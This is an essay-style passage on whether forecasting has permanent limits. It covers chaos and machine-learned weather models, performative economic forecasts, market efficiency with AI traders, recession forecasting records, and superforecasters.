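These figures measure how quickly simulations of the weather diverge from one another. If the model exaggerates how strongly clouds disturb large weather systems, the true limit is longer. An American model with a finer grid gave similar results, but Zhang and colleagues had the resources for only one pair of runs with it. They think errors will probably grow faster in more detailed models, which would shorten the limit.

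Today's forecasts go wrong mainly because they start from slightly wrong large-scale patterns. Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, cite an estimate that the butterfly effect would become the main source of error only if starting errors shrank to about a tenth of their present size. Durran and Gingrich (2014) suggest that these large-scale errors may often limit forecasts of medium-sized weather too.

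### How much have forecasts improved?

Meteorologists often measure a forecast's skill by how well its predicted departures from normal pressure patterns correlate with the real ones. By convention, a forecast is useful while this correlation is above 0.6. Zhang and colleagues report that the European Centre's forecasts stayed useful for about seven days in the late 1980s and about ten by 2018. If that pace of one day per decade continued, another three to five days would take 30 to 50 years.

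Hurricane forecasts improved at a similar pace. The US National Hurricane Center's average error in predicting an Atlantic storm's position five days ahead was smaller in 2016 than its two-day error in 1990.

Since then, machine-learned models have changed how forecasters work. They learn from decades of past weather instead of solving the equations of motion. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate* that these models now rival physics-based models at lead times of up to about a month, with a fraction of the computing power. They can still do worse than physics-based models on record-breaking extremes unlike anything in their training data, and most still get their starting states from physics-based models.

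Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that the company's model made three-day forecasts of tropical cyclones from 2023 and 2024 that were, on average, as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The improvement applied to a storm's path, its strength and the extent of its winds, and would have taken about a decade at the previous rate of progress. The model can produce a 15-day forecast in under a minute, so forecasters can look at 1,000 possible futures for each storm.

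The model uses a 28 km grid, though specialists had thought that predicting a storm's strength required much finer detail. Google DeepMind says that nobody fully understands why such coarse data are enough. The data evidently contained more information about future storms than earlier methods could extract, so those methods were further from the forecasting limit than their users could tell.

### Choosing the start with hindsight

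Unlike these gains, Vonich and Hakim's reach two weeks for a particular day's weather. They used a small version of GraphCast, a machine-learning model from Google DeepMind that takes two snapshots of the global atmosphere, six hours apart, and predicts the next one. They did the following for each of 732 start times, at midnight and noon on every day of 2020.

1. They ran a two-day forecast from the usual starting state, which they took from a reconstruction of past weather called ERA5.
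2. They compared every step of the forecast with what had really happened.
3. They traced the errors back through the network to work out how to change the starting state to reduce them.
4. They made a small change in that direction and repeated the process, up to 100 times.
5. They lengthened the forecast by three days and started again, until it covered 14 days.

At ten days, forecasts from the new starting states had 86% less squared error than forecasts from the usual ones, so a typical error was about 63% smaller. The reduction in squared error ranged from 77% to 91%. For 61 of the start times, Vonich and Hakim used more precise arithmetic and extended the process to 32 days. These forecasts of the pressure pattern stayed above the 0.6 threshold for 27.5 days, and their skill remained statistically detectable until day 33.

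The changes to GraphCast's starting states were about as large as forecasters' normal uncertainty about the atmosphere. So for each date, there was a plausible starting state from which GraphCast would have made a good forecast for weeks ahead.

But no forecaster could have identified that improved starting state on the day, because the second step uses the weather of the following weeks. Similarly, anyone can identify a winning lottery ticket after the draw, but that doesn't make the draw predictable.

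Vonich and Hakim's results suggest that forecasters would gain little by learning an average change from past data and applying it to every new starting state. Adding the average of all 732 changes to the usual starting states reduced the error by only 1–2%. Nearly all the benefit came from changes specific to the date, and the changes to temperature and wind lost most of their resemblance to earlier ones within a day or two. Vonich and Hakim say that finding good starting states in real time is still an open problem.

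They also argue that if errors from small scales ruined every forecast within two weeks, no starting state should produce an accurate forecast for longer. They suspect that in the atmosphere itself, small-scale errors affect large weather systems only weakly.

Hindsight weakens this argument, because chaos makes it easy to reach a single known outcome by slightly adjusting the starting value. Under the rule from the previous section, where each value is 4 × old value × (1 − old value), you can change any measured value by no more than one part in a million and reach whatever number you like 20 steps later. Matching a month of global weather is much harder. In the 32-day forecasts, Vonich and Hakim had to match about 60 times as many numbers as they could adjust, so this effect alone can't explain their success.

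A more serious worry is that errors in the starting state can cancel out a model's own errors. If GraphCast moved storms eastward too slowly, a starting state that placed them slightly too far east would improve the forecast. To check for this, Vonich and Hakim gave their improved starting states to Huawei's Pangu-Weather model. Some of its forecasts got worse, and its average reduction in squared error peaked at 21% on day four, when GraphCast's was 62%.

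Part of the gap may exist because Pangu-Weather accepts only one of the two snapshots and uses a finer grid, but much of the improvement was probably specific to GraphCast. In an earlier case study by Vonich and Hakim, *Predictability Limit of the 2021 Pacific Northwest Heatwave From Deep-Learning Sensitivity Analysis*, the two models improved by similar amounts, which suggested that the cancellation of model errors was unimportant. The larger sample makes that conclusion hard to defend.

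### Models without a butterfly effect

GraphCast may also be the wrong kind of model for finding the limit. Selz and Craig (2023) found that after tiny changes to Pangu-Weather's starting state, its forecasts drifted apart slowly, without the rapid early growth that physics-based models show. In a 2026 study, they tested six machine-learned models, including GraphCast, with starting differences a thousandth of the usual size, and compared them with a physics-based model detailed enough to simulate large storm clouds directly.

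In the physics-based model, tiny differences grew within hours wherever there were storms, then spread outwards and into larger systems. None of the machine-learned models reproduced this properly. Some showed no rapid growth, and others showed it only because of numerical noise. For some of the models affected by noise, the result depended on the type of computer chip.

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, attribute the missing butterfly effect to training data that leave out small, fast motions. They tested this on a simplified atmosphere with 8 slow variables, representing large-scale winds, and 256 fast ones, representing small-scale processes. Networks trained on only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them well and showed no butterfly effect. Networks of the same design trained on all the variables, at short intervals,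 showed something very like it, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained networks to predict the past. Friction smooths out small differences in the air, so a physical simulation run backwards magnifies them and soon breaks down. Yet a network trained on real weather could predict up to 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. The network had evidently learned a much smoother atmosphere than the real one.

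Pangu-Weather consists of four separate networks that step forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. As the step shortened from 24 hours to 1, the period of useful forecasts fell from 9.3 days to 2.0, and the growth of tiny starting differences became more like that in a physics-based model.

This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it. The one-hour network has to run 24 times to cover a day, so its own small errors have more chances to accumulate. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also found that it generated too much variation at the smallest scales, and they don't claim that its error growth is the real butterfly effect. The experiment with the simplified atmosphere is better evidence because they could control exactly what data each network was given.

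Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, tested four newer models that produce many possible forecasts instead of one. In all four, errors spread from smaller to larger scales, as they should, but the models didn't reproduce the rapid early growth at small scales well. The test covered only one start date, and three of the models began with small-scale errors already near their maximum, which left little room for growth. NeuralGCM, a hybrid of physics and machine learning, failed most clearly, because its small-scale errors began far below the maximum and didn't reach it.

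If the training data are the cause, comparing a machine-learned model's forecasts with one another can't reveal the atmosphere's limit, because the model lacks the process that is supposed to set it. The model's accuracy on real weather is still evidence about the limit, because the real atmosphere has clouds whether or not the model includes them. If the effects of clouds overwhelmed the large-scale pattern within two weeks, a smooth model's forecasts of that pattern would fail by then too.

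Hindsight might explain Vonich and Hakim's 27.5-day result, because someone who knows the weather on day 20 can adjust the forecast's starting conditions to allow for disturbances from clouds that nobody could have foreseen. The missing butterfly effect does not explain it, since they compared their forecasts with real weather.

### Odds, seasons and climate

The two-week limit applies to single forecasts of a particular day's weather. Forecasts of probabilities, or of averages over longer periods, can stay skilful for longer. In *Living with the butterfly effect* (2015), Buizza, Leutbecher and Thorpe measured how far ahead the European Centre's probabilities for temperature about 1.5 km up were detectably better than probabilities based on past climate.

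| Temperature averaged over | Northern hemisphere | Southern hemisphere | Tropics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 minutes | 23 days | 16.5 days | 22 days |
| 2 days | 25 days | 18 days | 26 days |
| 8 days | more than 28 days | 25 days | more than 28 days |

Buizza and colleagues note that forecasts have very little skill near these horizons. A forecast that correctly raises the chance of a warm day from 50% to 52% is more accurate than the long-run average, but the difference is too small to help anyone plan an outing.

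Averages are easier to predict because passing storms partly cancel out and slower influences remain. The sea surface, for example, changes much more slowly than the air. Forecasters can predict monthly average temperatures in parts of the tropical Pacific, including the periodic warming called El Niño, up to a year ahead.

Predictability also varies from day to day. Forecasters estimate it by running about 50 simulations from slightly different starting conditions. If the simulations stay close together, the atmosphere is in a predictable state. According to Palmer, aid agencies used to wait for a disaster before sending food and medicine, but now they send supplies when the probability forecast from these simulations exceeds a threshold chosen in advance. This works well only if the probabilities are well calibrated.

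Climate projections have a different kind of limit. Anyone can predict that next July in Chicago will be warmer than next January, although nobody can forecast the temperature there on 10 July six months ahead. Beucler and colleagues explain that climate scientists want to know how the statistics of the weather will change as conditions such as greenhouse gas levels change. Scientists can project these changes without predicting individual storms. But nobody has observed the conditions of the late 21st century, so a model that has learned only from the past may get them wrong.

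### What is permanent and what is disputed?

Forecasts of fine detail almost certainly have a permanent limit. Measurements always contain some error, and Selz and Craig report that in simulations tiny errors scramble the pattern of clouds within 6 to 12 hours. No forecaster will be able to say in March which village will have a thunderstorm on a given afternoon in June. Vonich and Hakim's results don't challenge this, because their version of GraphCast has a grid of about 100 km and they apply their conclusions only to large weather systems.

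For those large systems, the evidence that some limit exists is much stronger than the evidence that it is two weeks. Lorenz (1975) wrote that the theory that guarantees the eventual loss of predictability "says nothing about the rate of decay". Vonich and Hakim cite detailed simulations in which errors level off after about 17 days in the mid-latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics, and they think the real limit may be longer still. They suggest running their improved starting states in physics-based models. Their case would be much stronger if a model with realistic clouds also produced good forecasts a month ahead, but forecasters would still need a way to find such states without hindsight.

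A superintelligence could not extend day-to-day forecasts very far by reasoning better from current estimates of the atmosphere. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, realistic errors in the starting state removed all forecasting skill within 10 to 12 days, even though the model was perfect by construction. To forecast further ahead, a superintelligence would need a better estimate of the starting state, from new instruments or better analysis of existing observations. It could also make forecasts more accurate within the first ten days, a range in which hurricane forecasters have recently gained a day of lead time.

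## Does the economy have a permanent forecasting limit?

Economic forecasts can change the economy because people read them and change their plans, whereas a hurricane takes the same path whatever forecasters publish. If a newspaper predicts that a bank will fail, customers may rush to withdraw their money, and the bank may fail as a result. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern raised this as an objection to economic forecasting in general. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey *Performative Prediction* (2023), he argued that any forecast published with enough authority would influence the activity it predicted. He thought the same was true of all predictions about society.

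### Holmes and Moriarty

Morgenstern's best-known example comes from a Sherlock Holmes story. Holmes is fleeing to the Continent to escape Professor Moriarty, who wants to kill him, and has boarded a train from London to Dover that stops at Canterbury. If Holmes expects Moriarty to be waiting in Dover, he should get off at Canterbury. But Moriarty can work this out and go to Canterbury instead. In that case Holmes should stay on the train, and Moriarty can work that out too. Greater intelligence doesn't end the sequence, because each step of reasoning by one man gives the other a reason to take one more.

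Morgenstern returned to the example in a 1935 article. As the essay *Correct Foresight, Perfect Foresight, and Intertemporal Equilibrium* (2017) explains, he was attacking economic models in which everyone correctly foresees all the prices that matter to their plans.

He later found a way to stop the sequence. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), he and John von Neumann had each man leave his choice to chance. They gave Moriarty 100 points for catching Holmes, −50 if Holmes reaches the Continent, and 0 if Holmes gets off at Canterbury while Moriarty is in Dover, since Holmes is then still in England. Suppose Holmes gets off at Canterbury with probability q. Moriarty can expect

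- 100(1 − q) points from going to Dover
- 100q − 50(1 − q) points from going to Canterbury.

Moriarty's expected payoffs at the two stations are equal when q, the probability that Holmes gets off at Canterbury, is 60%. By a similar calculation, Moriarty should go to Dover with a probability of 60%. Holmes then has a 48% chance of dying.

So mutual prediction can limit forecasting accuracy. If Holmes decides by rolling a die, the best possible forecast is a 60% chance of Canterbury, which has an expected Brier score of 0.24. A superintelligence in Moriarty's place could do no better unless it saw the die. But this limit applies only when people randomise well, and people who try to act randomly usually fall into patterns that a good predictor could find. Also, most people making economic decisions, such as a baker raising the price of bread, aren't trying to be unpredictable.

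### Can a published forecast come true?

In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that a public forecast of prices can be correct even when people react to it, but the forecaster has to allow for the reaction. Herbert Simon showed the same for election forecasts that year.

Suppose an agency publishes the probability p of a recession next year. The gloomier the forecast, the more the government spends and the further the central bank cuts interest rates, so the true probability becomes

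0.7 − 0.5p.

If the agency ignores the reaction, it will publish 0.7. The true probability will then be 0.35, so the forecast will be much too gloomy. To publish a forecast that matches the true probability, the agency has to solve p = 0.7 − 0.5p. This gives 1.5p = 0.7, so p is 7/15, or about 0.467.

The agency could get close to 7/15 by trial and error. If it started at 0.7 and then kept publishing the probability that resulted from its last forecast, its next forecasts would be 0.35, 0.525, 0.438 and 0.481, each closer to 7/15 than the last. This works because people's reaction is only half as large as the change in the forecast. If the reaction were larger than the change, each correction would be larger than the one before, and the agency would need to know the reaction in advance.

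A correct forecast exists whenever the reaction is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the forecast makes only a small change in the outcome. Let g(p) be the true probability after the agency publishes p. The difference g(p) − p is at least zero when p is 0 and at most zero when p is 1. Because it changes without jumps as p rises, it must equal zero for some p, and that forecast is correct. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this argument to many quantities at once, such as all the prices in a market.

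Feedback also weakens the case for honest forecasting. The proof that the Brier score rewards honesty holds only if the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. Here the agency would get its best expected score by publishing 0.475, although the true probability would then be 0.4625. The gain over publishing 7/15 is only about 0.0001, but it can be much larger when people react differently.

Many economists built on the 1954 result, but some social scientists thought it rarely applies. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) mentions critics such as Richard Henshel, who doubted that people's reactions are continuous. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a whole economy in which people trade under uncertainty. He found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on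 a very narrow class of data.

### What if people do the opposite?

Suppose a radio station publishes the chance of a traffic jam on a bridge every morning. If the forecast is 50% or less, drivers use the bridge and the chance of a jam is 80%. If it is higher, they stay away and the chance is 20%, so no forecast the station publishes can match the actual chance of a jam.

Like Foster and Vohra's forecaster, the station can still be right on average by choosing its forecasts at random. Suppose it gives a 50% chance of a jam on half the days and 51% on the other half. Jams form on 80% of the first group and 20% of the second, or 50% of days overall. A listener who treats the two forecasts as the same number will think the station is perfectly calibrated, even though separate records for each would show that both are badly wrong.

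*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves a much more general version. Perdomo and three colleagues had introduced the term "performative prediction" in 2020 for predictions that influence what they predict. In the new proof, a forecaster starts with no idea how people will react, and their reactions need not be continuous. She chooses a list of tests for systematic error, such as whether her forecasts run too high for young people. She learns by publishing forecasts and seeing what happens, keeps every forecasting rule she used, and picks one of them at random for each new case. Her average error on every test shrinks towards zero, about as fast as it would if nobody reacted. The tests in the paper's examples can't distinguish forecasts that are almost identical, which is why the radio station's method would pass them.

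Perdomo also shows that such forecasts can be useless. In his example, the true probability is one percentage point above any forecast up to 50% and one point below any higher forecast. The calibrated forecaster keeps her forecasts near 50%, the event happens half the time, and her Brier score is about 0.25, roughly the worst she could get in this example. If she always said 0%, the event would happen 1% of the time and her score would be 0.01.

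This seriously complicates predictive accuracy as a standard, because an influential forecaster can score well by making the world easier to predict. An analyst who says a bank will certainly fail may be right only because he said it. To compare two minds fairly, a judge should keep their forecasts secret until the outcome is known, or ask each to predict the effects of several possible announcements. Secrecy also answers Morgenstern, because a reasoner who tells nobody her forecast doesn't have to allow for reactions to it, though she still has to predict how people will react to other forecasts.

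### Popper, Lucas, Knight and Hayek

Four other arguments for a permanent limit don't depend on publishing the forecast. One is from Karl Popper, who argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that the course of history depends heavily on the growth of knowledge. Nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will discover, he reasoned, because anyone who could state next year's discovery today would already have made it. He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history.

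Popper's argument is convincing against anyone who wants to describe the economy of 2076 in detail. But a forecaster can estimate the probability that fusion power will be cheaper than coal by 2050 without knowing how to build the reactor. Popper also accepted economic predictions of what will happen under stated conditions. His argument also depends on whose discoveries the forecaster wants to predict. A mind that had already worked out how to make a better battery might predict quite well when human engineers would work it out, though it could not state its own future discoveries in advance.

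In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas warned that patterns in past data may disappear when policy changes, because people change what they expect. Suppose unemployment is 5% minus the number of percentage points by which inflation exceeds people's expectations. Inflation has averaged 2%, so people expect 2%, and in the occasional year when it reached 4%, unemployment fell to 3%. The government then aims for 4% inflation every year to keep unemployment low. A forecaster who relies on the old pattern will predict 3% unemployment, but once people expect 4% inflation, unemployment will return to 5%.

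Someone who understood how people form expectations would have predicted this, so Lucas's critique is an argument against one kind of model, not against forecasting in general. *LGB+* (2026) compares statistical methods with a survey of professional forecasters, and it supports this reading. When policy shifts change how the economy behaves, the professionals' judgment and up-to-date information give them an edge over purely statistical methods. They would have no edge if the new behaviour were unpredictable in principle.

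Frank Knight argued in 1921 that some uncertainty has no probabilities. An insurer can count how many houses burn down each year, but the founder of a new kind of business has no similar cases to count. John Maynard Keynes held a similar view and said nobody could put a probability on the price of copper twenty years ahead. But even without similar cases to count, some probabilities are plainly worse than others. It would be a mistake to give a 90% chance that copper will be a thousand times more expensive in twenty years. Scoring rules can also assess forecasts of events that happen only once, as long as there are many forecasts, which can all be about different things. Knight's argument is stronger for rare or distant events, because there may never be enough outcomes to show who forecasts them best.

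In his 1974 Nobel lecture, Friedrich Hayek said that economists can predict only patterns. For instance, they can predict that a low legal limit on rents will cause a shortage of flats, but not which families will go without. He compared the economy to a ball game. Someone who knew the state of every player's attention, muscles and lungs at each moment could predict the result, but nobody can gather those facts. In his earlier essay *Economics and Knowledge*, he had argued that the part of economics that can be tested against experience consists of claims about how people acquire knowledge.

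Hayek's limit comes from missing data, so better data should raise it. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata*, tested this on the tens of thousands of individual prices that British statisticians record each month. They summarised price changes in 11 spending categories and trained a machine-learning method to forecast inflation up to two years ahead. Before 2020, its forecasts were worse than simple projections from past inflation at every horizon. After 2020, when inflation became volatile, they were better at nearly every horizon. The researchers also combined several forecasts, giving more weight to whichever had recently done best. The combination roughly matched the simple projection before 2020 and beat it at all 24 monthly horizons afterwards.

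Scattered facts therefore contain useful information, at least after large shocks. But no one records what a shopper would buy at a price she has never seen, and she may not know either. Of the four arguments, Hayek's gives the best reason to expect a lasting limit on predicting details, though like chaos theory it doesn't rule out better forecasts of averages.

### Can a better reasoner beat the market?

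Financial prices are especially hard to predict because so many people profit by predicting them. Suppose a company is waiting for the result of a drug trial. Its shares will be worth £150 if the drug works and £50 if it doesn't. If traders think it has a 60% chance of working, they will pay £110. The price then has a 60% chance of rising by £40 and a 40% chance of falling by £60, so the expected change is zero.

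Paul Samuelson proved a general version of this in 1965, and Eugene Fama's work made it famous as the efficient market hypothesis. If a price already reflects everything traders know, they can't predict which way it will move next. (Real shares also rise a little on average, to reward people for waiting and taking risks.)

The hypothesis is only that price changes are unpredictable given what traders know. Suppose a better reasoner learns from published research that the drug's chance is really 80%. To her the shares are worth £130, so she expects to gain £20 on each one she buys at £110. Her buying pushes the price up. Once it reaches £130, it reflects what she knows, so she can no longer predict its direction or expect to profit, though she is as good at judging drugs as before. Anyone can now infer the 80% chance from the price, which gives them a forecast with an expected Brier score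 of 0.16 instead of 0.20.

Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1980 that prices can't be fully efficient if information is costly. If prices reflected everything that research could reveal, nobody would pay for research, and prices would no longer reflect its findings. Prices therefore contain just enough error to cover the cost of finding it. A reasoner who could do the research more cheaply could profit from errors too small to cover other people's costs.

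She would also have to be quick. Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, gave several AI models the news about large US companies at 9:15 a.m., shortly before the stock market opened. They fixed their analysis before unsealing the share prices for January to July 2026. Three commercial models' readings of the news had a correlation of about 0.075 with share price moves between the previous day's close and the opening, but almost none with later moves. The readings captured some of the news's effect on prices, but other traders had already acted on it.

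A fourth model, which Dehkordi and colleagues had trained themselves, looked promising in late 2025, when its forecasts of the day's price moves had a correlation of 0.065 with the actual moves. In the sealed test, the correlation fell to 0.020. None of the trading strategies the researchers had registered in advance held up after trading costs and a correction for the number of variants they had tried.

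Some evidence points against a permanent limit. *Autonomous Market Intelligence* (2026) reports that an AI agent earned statistically significant abnormal returns at a daily frequency, after decades of shrinking opportunities for such returns. Grossman and Stiglitz's argument allows for these profits, at least until enough rivals use similar agents.

### What happens when superior traders compete?

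If two reasoners both see that the drug has an 80% chance, each will try to buy before the other. The price will reach £130 almost at once, and neither will earn much.

Shimao (2026), in *The opposing informational effects of AI trading*, models a market in which investors can learn in two ways. One investor visits a supplier and discovers unexpectedly strong orders, a fact nobody else has. Another uses a powerful AI to find a subtle pattern in reports that anyone can download. Shimao shows that, under certain assumptions, the value of extra analysis to an investor is

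(what the analysis reveals about the payoff beyond the price and her other information) ÷ (her aversion to risk).

Once rivals have traded on an analysis, the price already reflects much of it, so repeating the analysis reveals less. In simulated markets with neural networks as traders, the benefit of upgrading to a stronger model fell by 44% as more traders adopted it.

The same competition made prices worse at revealing new facts. An investor whose AI can already infer good sales from public reports learns less from visiting the supplier, so her trades respond less to what she finds there. In one of Shimao's examples, the precision with which prices revealed private information fell by about 16% after advanced AI entered the market and investors retrained their models. But people with weak forecasting tools gained, because they could infer other people's analysis from the price. Real data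 fit this last result. When Shimao added share prices and other market information to forecasts of company earnings, the squared error fell by 0.60% for a simple model and 0.14% for a more powerful one.

Hedge funds' results also suggest that an advantage fades. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026) describes research in which funds that used AI beat others at first, but their lead shrank over time, even among early adopters. Some theorists expect AI traders to speed up this decline by converging on the same trades. *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (2026) assumes this convergence in its model, where AI makes each trader's predictions more accurate but profitable prediction harder. In the hedge fund research, however, the returns of AI funds moved together less than those of other funds, which casts doubt on the assumption.

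A lone superior reasoner could profit for as long as it kept noticing things before prices reflected them. If every trader reasoned equally well, each might make almost no profit, although together they would know far more than today's traders.

### How many recessions did forecasters foresee?

Economists are notorious for missing recessions. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) examined average private-sector forecasts for 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. It defined a recession as a year in which a country's output fell, which happened in 153 of 1,306 cases, and counted the recession as foreseen if the growth forecast was below zero.

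| Date of forecast | Recessions missed | False alarms | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 148 | 8 | 156 |
| October of the year before | 139 | 18 | 157 |
| April of the same year | 69 | 27 | 96 |
| October of the same year | 35 | 33 | 68 |

Someone who never forecast a recession would have made 153 mistakes, slightly fewer than the economists made in their forecasts from the year before. The International Monetary Fund's forecasts were about as bad.

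Counting misses this way is unfair to forecasters, because it treats an uncertain forecast as a definite answer. An economist who thinks there is a 30% chance of a recession may reasonably publish a growth forecast of 1%. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who never gave a recession more than a 40% chance would appear to miss every recession. But An and colleagues also report that in April of the year before a recession, the average forecast was about 3% growth, close to the forecast for other years. The forecasts barely separated recession years from other years, so their resolution was poor.

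Forecasters' revisions suggest that they could have done better. If a forecaster who has just cut her growth forecast will probably cut it again next month, she should have cut it further the first time. An and colleagues found this kind of gradual revision before recessions. Some of it may come from picking out recession years in hindsight, since those years usually brought a run of bad news. But they found that forecasters were even slower to revise in ordinary years, which hindsight can't easily explain. Because the revisions were predictable from past forecasts, the errors were too, so these forecasters were not epistemically efficient, even relative to someone who knew only those forecasts.

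An and colleagues consider two explanations for the failures. Forecasters may lack information, or they may have little incentive to warn, because the embarrassment of a false alarm can outweigh the credit for a correct warning. Forecasters also missed strong booms, even by the end of the boom year. An and colleagues take this as some evidence that forecasters lack information, which they use broadly to include having models that can't produce large swings.

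### Are machines doing better?

Many tests of language models as economic forecasters are worthless because the models were trained on text that reports the outcomes. In *ChatMacro*, Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) prompted OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo to forecast US inflation every hour from May 2024 to June 2025. They also prompted it to forecast as if from various earlier dates. These backdated forecasts followed inflation closely until about April 2023, when the model's training data may have ended, and then got much worse. Its real forecasts were less accurate than those of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland.

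GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, but newer ones have the same problem with pretend dates. Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, tested modern language models for hindsight and related biases in economic forecasts, and none passed. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, estimated how likely a model was to have absorbed what later happened to a company. This likelihood fell to almost zero right after the training data ended. Before then, the model's forecasts were better where the likelihood was high.

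In live tests, the best models have roughly matched professional forecasters. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) compared four language models with the Bloomberg consensus, an average of professional forecasts, on US economic data for November 2025 to March 2026. The best model, GPT-5, was statistically tied with the consensus. According to EconoTimes' *Czech central bank AI matches economists in GDP forecasts* (2026), the bank's machine-learning model forecasts quarterly output with an average error of 0.22 percentage points, compared with 0.21 for its economists.

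Since the end of 2022, the European Central Bank has used a machine-learning model that weighs 60 economic indicators and gives a range of likely outcomes for inflation. *Navigating uncertain times with the help of artificial intelligence* (2026), by the model's developers, Arce, Klieber and colleagues, reports some success. In two quarters of 2025, the model's range lay mostly or entirely above the official projection for inflation excluding energy and food, and inflation turned out 0.2 percentage points higher than projected. This is encouraging, but two quarters can't establish much.

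Forecasting company earnings may be easier. Roberts (2026), in *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street*, reports that an AI from Samaya beat analysts' estimates in 40 of 50 cases. If each case were a coin toss, a record at least that good would occur about once in 80,000 attempts. But about three-quarters of large US companies usually report higher earnings than analysts expect, so adding a little to every estimate might beat the analysts nearly as often.

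The inflation surge of 2021–22 was a harder test. *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026) compared three-month-ahead forecasts of the peak in US inflation, 8.98%. All of them were too low. The closest, 8.56%, came from the simplest method, which assumes that inflation will stay where it is, while a machine-learning method called a random forest produced a forecast of 7.29%. *Deep-π* (2026), which uses a neural network to estimate the trend in inflation, did much better than professional forecasters while inflation was rising, but the professionals were better at anticipating its fall.

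In calmer times, inflation may be hard to predict because central banks control it. If a central bank with a 2% target expects 3% inflation, it will raise interest rates until it expects 2%. The remaining departures from the target are mostly ones it failed to foresee. Similarly, a good thermostat makes a room's temperature easy to predict to within a degree but hard to predict to a tenth of a degree. This may be one reason economists have struggled to beat very simple inflation forecasts. If so, better forecasters at the central bank would make inflation steadier and leave less for anyone else to predict.

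### Does past failure show a ceiling?

Meteorologists could estimate the limit of weather forecasts by running a trusted model twice from slightly different starting states. Economists can't do this convincingly because they have no model of the economy that is nearly as good. They have to judge the limit from forecasting records, and failed forecasts alone can't establish that a limit exists.

These records show clear signs of poor methods and incentives. Forecasters revised their numbers too slowly, and detailed price data improved inflation forecasts after 2020, so earlier methods had left some useful information unused. The similar accuracy of machines and professionals is weak evidence of a forecasting limit. Both may have reached the best accuracy possible with the available data, or they may make the same mistakes because they learn from much the same history.

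Some economic events have causes that no forecaster could have observed in time. In April 2019 there was no sign of the virus that would cause a worldwide recession the following year. A superintelligence with access to every economic statistic could have estimated how often pandemics happen and how much damage one would do, but it could not have known that one would begin within months. By late February 2020, the virus was spreading in several countries, and a good forecaster could have expected a recession well before it appeared in official figures.

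## How close are the best forecasters of world events to the limit?

As with the economy, researchers have to use forecasting records to judge how accurately anyone could predict wars and elections. Those records go back about forty years, and the best forecasters are now much more accurate than the experts whom researchers first tested.

### From experts to superforecasters

*AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going. Tetlock began asking experts for probabilities and scoring their accuracy. By the time he published *Expert Political Judgment* in 2005, he had about 80,000 probability estimates from 284 people who commented on politics or economics for a living. A typical question had three possible outcomes, such as a country's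 growth rising, falling or staying about the same. On average, the experts were about as accurate as someone who gives every outcome the same probability, and less accurate than simple rules such as expecting a recent trend to continue. On questions about five years ahead, even their small advantage over chance had mostly disappeared. *AI Forecasting is Quietly Reaching Human Expert Level* notes that confident pundits did worst.

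In 2011 IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, launched a series of forecasting tournaments. Tetlock and his colleagues recruited thousands of volunteers, picked out the most accurate 2% each year, and put them in teams. These were the first superforecasters. About 70% of them stayed in the top 2% the following year, far more than luck could explain. Superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary volunteers looking 100 days ahead.

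Within a decade, volunteers in a forecasting tournament showed that the 2005 results were not the limit of political forecasting. The comparison is a little unfair to the experts, because most tournament questions were about the coming year and many of theirs were about much later events. But the volunteers had no secret information, so they were using the news better than ordinary forecasters did.

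### Football, films and families

In *Prediction Without Markets* (2010), Sharad Goel, Daniel Reeves and colleagues found what looks like a low limit on predictive accuracy. They compared prediction markets, where people bet on events and the prices serve as forecasts, with much simpler models on thousands of American football and baseball games and on the box-office takings of Hollywood films. The sports model used only which team was playing at home and how often each team had been winning. The film model used the number of screens a film would open on and how often people had searched for it online. The markets' typical error was only about 3% smaller than the simple model's for sport, and 6% smaller for films.

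The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that these percentages look small partly because sport is hard to predict. Leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched, since few people would watch a game with a known winner. By his account, the market's gain over the simple model was half as large as the gain from learning how good the two teams were.

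Goel and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection by looking separately at the 37% of football games in which a team with a winning record played one with a losing record. The market's lead was small there too. Its typical error was 13.0 points, compared with 13.5 for the simple model and 15.1 for a model based only on which team was at home. However, the outcome of even a lopsided football game is far from certain, while the answers to many questions about world events are nearly certain. Alexander reports that the sports markets beat a forecaster who always says 50% by 0.04 on the Brier score, where lower is better. On the forecasting website Metaculus, professional forecasters beat the same baseline by 0.13. A limit measured on football therefore can't be applied to geopolitics.

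Reeves still expects a ceiling close to current performance. He writes in *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* that most predictions are about as hard as predicting next month's weather, and that even a superintelligence couldn't do much better than giving the stronger team a 60% chance. In a footnote, he says this limit may not hold for a real superintelligence and that he has the next couple of years in mind.

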